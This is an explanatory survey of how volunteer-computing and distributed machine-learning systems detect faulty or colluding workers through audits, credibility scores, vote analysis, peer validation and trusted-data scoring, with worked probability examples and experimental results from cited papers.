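*Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of input and output errors on home computers that put the overall error rate at 0.0022 per task. If two such computers fail independently, both get the same task wrong with a probability of 0.0022², or about five times in a million tasks. If each wrong answer is one of 1,000 equally likely values, both computers return the same wrong answer about five times in a billion tasks.

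Two colluders can match their results whenever they like if they hold both copies of a task, so their only obstacle is getting both. If 1% of the volunteers collude and the server assigns tasks at random, colluders get both copies of one task in 10,000, about 20,000 times as often as the accidental match occurs.

Even with a third copy of each task, colluding volunteers get far more wrong results accepted than independent ones. Suppose 3.5% of the volunteers are corrupted and each lies on 3.35% of its tasks, the rates measured for the worst tenth of the faulty computers. By the formulas of Silaghi and colleagues, a majority vote among three then accepts about four wrong results per million tasks if the liars act independently, even if all wrong answers match. If they collude and lie only where they hold a majority, with each member proposing a lie at the same rate of 3.35%, the vote accepts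 about 240. If they lie on every task where they hold a majority, it accepts about 3,600.

### Checking against a trusted answer

The server can compare a worker's answer with one it trusts, rather than with other workers' answers. Sarmenta calls this spot-checking in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. The server occasionally gives a worker a task whose answer it already knows, and expels the worker if it answers incorrectly.

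The server can tell which workers are wrong by checking their answers against its own trusted result, no matter how many workers collude on the same wrong answer. Comparing workers only with each other can't guarantee this.

Suppose the server checks each result with probability *a*, the audit rate, and the worker can't tell which results it will check. A worker that returns *m* false results then escapes with probability

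(1 − *a*)^*m*.

| Audit rate | 1 lie | 10 lies | 50 lies | 100 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

The formula doesn't contain the number of colluders. At an audit rate of 5%, a worker that returns only false results submits an average of 19 before the server catches it. Ten such workers submit an average of 190 in total, whether they collude or act independently. Audits also take little computation. If 15 workers each return one result per round, a 5% audit rate requires the server to do three quarters of one worker's computation, whereas assigning each file to three workers triples the cluster's work.

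Audits are much weaker against rare faults. In the study of home computers, the faulty computers failed on an average of 0.34% of their tasks. With a 5% audit rate, the server would catch such a computer about once in 5,900 tasks. Expelling every computer that ever made a mistake would also be wasteful, since 35% of the computers made at least one. The study estimated that this could remove up to 40% of the project's computing capacity. It concluded that majority voting was the most reliable method, which holds for independent errors.

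A low escape probability also doesn't help if the first false result does all the damage. In volunteer computing, the server can wait until the end of a batch before it uses the results. If it catches a worker cheating, it discards everything that worker returned and has the tasks redone. In training, each update builds on the previous ones, so undoing a false update means going back to an earlier version of the model. Audits of training therefore work best combined with a robust rule that limits the damage from any one round.

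### The best rate at which to lie

A saboteur can lie less often to last longer. Suppose it does *n* tasks and lies on each with probability *s*. It faces about *a* × *n* checks and survives them with probability (1 − *s*)^(*a* × *n*). The damage from survivors is proportional to *s* times this probability, which is highest when *s* is about 1/(*a* × *n*). If a share *ε* of the workers is corrupted, Sarmenta gives the resulting limit on the share of accepted results that are wrong as roughly

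(*ε*/(1 − *ε*)) × 1/(*e* × *a* × *n*),

where *e* is 2.718. With 20% of the workers corrupted, an audit rate of 10% and 50 tasks per worker, this is 1.8%. The checks make the computation about 11% longer, while voting at least doubles it. But to halve the error, the server needs twice as many checks per worker, whereas each extra matching vote reduces independent errors by a constant factor.

The limit on the error rate assumes that an expelled worker stays out. If workers can return under new names, a saboteur does best to leave after a few tasks. For workers that leave after *l* tasks, the limit is about *ε*/(*a* × *l*), where *a* is the audit rate. At an audit rate of 10%, a saboteur that leaves after ten tasks faces one check on average, and the limit is *ε*, the error rate without any checks.

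### Credibility scores

Sarmenta combines spot checks and votes in a single score called credibility. A result's credibility is the estimated probability that it is correct, given how many workers agree on it and how many checks those workers have passed. The server keeps sending out a task until one result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, if 20% of workers are corrupted, the chance that a worker that has passed five checks returns a wrong answer is at most about 1.8%. If two such workers agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.018², or 0.03%. After more checks, one worker's answer may be enough.

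In simulations with 200 workers, 20% of them saboteurs, this method reached an error rate of one in a million at about three times the running time of an unprotected system, while majority voting would have needed more than 32 times the running time. But each simulated saboteur returned wrong results at random with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Multiplying 0.018 by 0.018 is justified only if the two workers err independently.

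Colluders can exploit this by comparing their task lists. If the server gives each test to a single worker, any task that two colluders share must be a real one. By lying only on shared tasks, they pass every check, their credibility rises, and the server accepts their false answers sooner. Reusing a small stock of tests also fails, because colluders will notice when too many of them have received the same task and recognize it as a test. In both cases the audit rate on the tasks where they lie is zero, so they are certain to escape detection.

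The server can avoid this by auditing ordinary tasks. Once the answers are in, it picks a task at random and recomputes it. The colluders have no special test to recognise, but the server must do new computation for every check.

Sarmenta also tried using votes as spot checks, so that a worker fails the check if it loses a vote. This lowered the running time to just over 2.5 times that of an unprotected system, even when expelled workers could return. But the server no longer compares a worker's result with an answer it knows is correct. If two colluders outvote an honest worker, the server expels the honest worker and credits the colluders with a passed check. Requiring high credibility before a vote counts makes this unlikely when liars act independently, but not when colluders have built up credibility by lying selectively.

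### Finding colluders in old votes

Silaghi and colleagues look for colluders without a trusted answer, by examining many votes together. They use three copies of every task because, with only two, a pair of colluders could hold both and return matching answers. If an honest worker holds the third copy, the votes show a disagreement.

The server postpones its decisions until it has collected enough votes. It then uses a statistical model to identify workers that often lose votes, as independent liars do. After setting these aside, it treats the remaining conflicts as suspicious because the workers that lost them show no sign of being faulty. It looks for colluders among the winners and sends the disputed tasks out again. In simulations, this was quite effective as long as honest workers were in the majority. Staab also reports successfully identifying malicious workers with a collusion-detection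 algorithm for volunteer computing.

Silaghi and colleagues assume that the colluders want to win votes and don't know about the later analysis. Colluders who do know about it can choose to lie only on tasks where they hold all three copies. If 10% of the workers collude, they have a majority on 2.8% of tasks and hold every copy of 0.1%. They would have to give up 27 of every 28 lies, but the rest would cause no disagreement. Aspis has the same weakness, because three liars can agree on a false result for the one file that only they hold. Recomputing random tasks would still expose them.

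Penalties can also deter colluders. Silaghi and colleagues describe a game-theoretic study of paid workers, which found that a server doesn't need to repeat tasks, even if workers collude, as long as it audits some results and punishes cheating severely enough. If the server audits 5% of results, a worker gets away with 19 lies on average for each one caught, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain from a lie. Volunteers earn no money, so a project can't fine them.

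### Workers that audit one another

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) applies random audits to neural network training without a trusted server. The method is meant for research groups or volunteers who pool machines over the internet. All workers have the same public dataset, and a public random seed determines which examples each one must use in each round, so any worker can recompute any other worker's gradient.

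In each round, every worker first publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient changes at all. Each worker then collects a different slice of everyone's gradient, combines these slices by centred clipping and sends back the result. After that, the workers draw a random number, which selects some of them as validators and assigns each validator a worker to check. The validator recomputes that worker's gradient and compares its hash with the published one, and does not compute its own gradient in the next round.

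No single worker can control the draw. Each worker picks a secret random string and publishes its hash. After all the hashes are published, the workers reveal their strings and combine them. The result is unpredictable if at least one worker is honest. A worker might try to avoid an unfavorable result by refusing to reveal its string, which would force a new draw, so the others can ban any worker that drops out.

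If a validator reports a mismatch, every worker recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the accused worker if its gradient was wrong, and otherwise they ban the validator. A coalition can't win the dispute by outvoting honest workers, because each honest worker relies on its own calculation.

Colluders can, however, approve one another's work. Suppose 7 of 16 workers are corrupted and the draw selects one validator per round. Each corrupted worker has a 1/16 chance of being checked, and 9 of the 15 possible validators are honest. The effective audit rate is therefore 1/16 × 9/15 = 0.0375, instead of 0.0625 with a trusted validator. A worker that lies 50 times has a 15% chance of escaping detection, compared with 4% if the validator is trusted. Collusion weakens the audit but can't disable it, because the colluders don't know in advance whether one of their own will be the validator.

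Comparing fingerprints also exposes small shifts that statistical filters can't detect, such as those used in the ALIE attack. But it requires honest machines to produce exactly the same bits, and the rounding differences that Aspis tolerates on GPUs would change a fingerprint.

A corrupted worker can also cheat when it combines its slice. To detect this, every worker publishes a number calculated from its own slice, the combined slice and a random direction drawn after the result is fixed. If the slice was combined correctly, these numbers sum to zero. Colluders can falsify their numbers to make the sum zero, but validators also check the numbers.

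Some offences are visible only to the victim, such as withholding data from a single worker. The victim can have the offender removed, but must leave as well. If a corrupted worker uses this rule to remove an honest one, the corrupted share goes from *q*/*K* to (*q* − 1)/(*K* − 2), which is lower as long as corrupted workers are a minority. With 7 corrupted workers out of 16, the share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

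### What the peer audits achieved

Gorbunov and colleagues prove that training converges if fewer than half of the workers are corrupted and the corrupted set stays the same. The corrupted workers may collude and know everything except the honest workers' private keys and secret random strings. Centred clipping limits how far they can move one update, and the bans limit how many updates they can move on average. If the target error is small enough, the bound on the number of rounds needed to reach it is the same as with only honest workers, apart from constant factors.

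In the experiments, 16 workers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Seven of them were corrupted. They behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds, then attacked every round until the others banned them, usually within 150 rounds. When chosen as validators, they never accused anyone. With strong clipping, one validator per round was enough for the model to recover from every attack except ALIE, which required two. Two validators out of 16 workers use an eighth of the total computation. Most of the other defences, including a median computed by a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks.

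The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, again with seven corrupted. One validator was enough for training to recover from reversed gradients, false labels and large vectors in a common random direction. They did not test ALIE or inner-product manipulation on this model, because the attackers would have had to exchange gradients an additional time in each round. The communication needed to coordinate an attack can therefore limit collusion in training.

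Open projects also need to admit new workers, which brings back the problem of attackers returning under new names. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring newcomers to compute gradients honestly for many consecutive rounds before their results count. An attacker can still create many identities, but each one has to do this work, so the attacker's influence depends on its computing power. They describe this as a heuristic, and their convergence proof covers the case where workers can be removed but not added.

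### Settling disputes with a few computations

Random audits can miss a false result. If several workers hold each file, the server can instead use their disagreements to decide what to recompute. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* does this with as few as *q* + 1 copies of each file, while DRACO needs 2*q* + 1. One honest result for each file is enough to contradict a false one, and the server then determines which is correct.

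Take three workers, one of them corrupted, and three files with gradients of 2, 3 and 4. The server wants the sum, 9. Each worker holds two files and sends one weighted sum:

| Worker | Weighted sum | Correct value | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | half of file 1 + file 2 | 4 | 4 |
| U2 | file 2 − file 3 | −1 | −1 |
| U3 | half of file 1 + file 3 | 5 | 6 |

Any two workers' values are enough to compute the total. U1 and U3 give 4 + 6 = 10, while U2 and U3 give −1 + 2 × 6 = 11. The totals differ because U3's error counts once in the first pair and twice in the second, so U3 can't shift both by the same amount.

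The server now narrows the dispute by halving the set of files. It asks for the same sums without file 3. U1 sends 4, U2 sends 3, and U3 sends 2 instead of 1. The two pairs claim totals of 6 and 7 for files 1 and 2. When the server asks about file 2 alone, both pairs give 3, so they disagree on file 1, with claims of 3 and 4. In the second pair, only U3 holds file 1. The server computes that gradient itself and gets 2, which exposes U3. The reports of U1 and U2 then give the correct total, 2 × 4 − (−1) = 9.

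With *q* corrupted workers, the server compares *q* + 1 overlapping groups. The paper proves that colluders can't make all these groups agree on a wrong total, although they could with only *q* groups. Each round of halving ends with one computation by the server and exposes at least one corrupted worker. With *q* + *u* copies, where *u* lies between 1 and *q* + 1, the server needs at most *q* + 1 − *u* rounds and does one computation in each.

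For 15 workers, four of them corrupted, and 15 files, the limits are:

| Copies of each file | Rounds | Files the server computes | Extra numbers the workers send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 192 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 132 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra communication is tiny because the server can settle the dispute using a single gradient entry on which the groups differ. However, each halving step adds a delay because the workers have to wait for the next query. The analysis also ignores rounding errors, which could make honest groups appear to disagree.

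A coalition gains little here even if its members back one another's claims at every step, because the server eventually computes the disputed file itself. If the server permanently excludes the workers it exposes and the coalition's membership stays fixed, the coalition can force at most *q* such computations over the whole training run.

### Scoring workers on the server's own data

All these checks require someone to repeat a worker's task, which the server can't do in federated learning. But the server can still test whether a gradient is useful. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes scoring each worker by how much its gradient improves the model on a small dataset that the server trusts.

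In each round, the server tests every worker's gradient separately, measuring how much it reduces the model's error on the trusted data. Suppose four gradients change the error by −0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and +0.5. The server ignores the two that increase the error and divides the weight between the other two in proportion to their improvement, giving 0.75 and 0.25. An honest gradient may increase the error by chance, so the server blends these weights with those of the previous round. If all four workers started with 0.25 and the server takes a simple average of the old and new weights, the results are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The last two workers have no effect in this round but keep some weight for the next.

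The score doesn't depend on whether other workers agree, so colluders can't support a harmful gradient by sending copies of it. Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence with only one honest worker, but this method's guarantee weakens as the honest share shrinks. The method's accuracy also depends on how similar the honest workers' data are and how well the server's sample represents that data.

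The experiments used heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public dataset as the trusted data. The table shows F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. SimBant scores workers by how closely their updated models' outputs match those of the server's own model. AutoBant searches for the combination of weights that most reduces the error on the trusted data.

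| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 corrupted | Inner-product manipulation, 4 of 5 | ALIE, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Bant and SimBant kept working even when four of the five hospitals were corrupted, a case in which rules that rely on an honest majority can't guarantee that training will work. AutoBant's result with false labels shows that trusted data alone isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on how the server turns scores into weights.

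However, colluders could add a small harmful shift to gradients that still reduce the error on the server's trusted data, and the server would give those gradients weight. They could plant a backdoor that affects only marked images in the same way, if the server's data contain no such images. The published tests included no backdoor attacks. Conversely, an honest hospital's gradients could raise the error on the server's data even though they would improve the model for that hospital's unusual patients.
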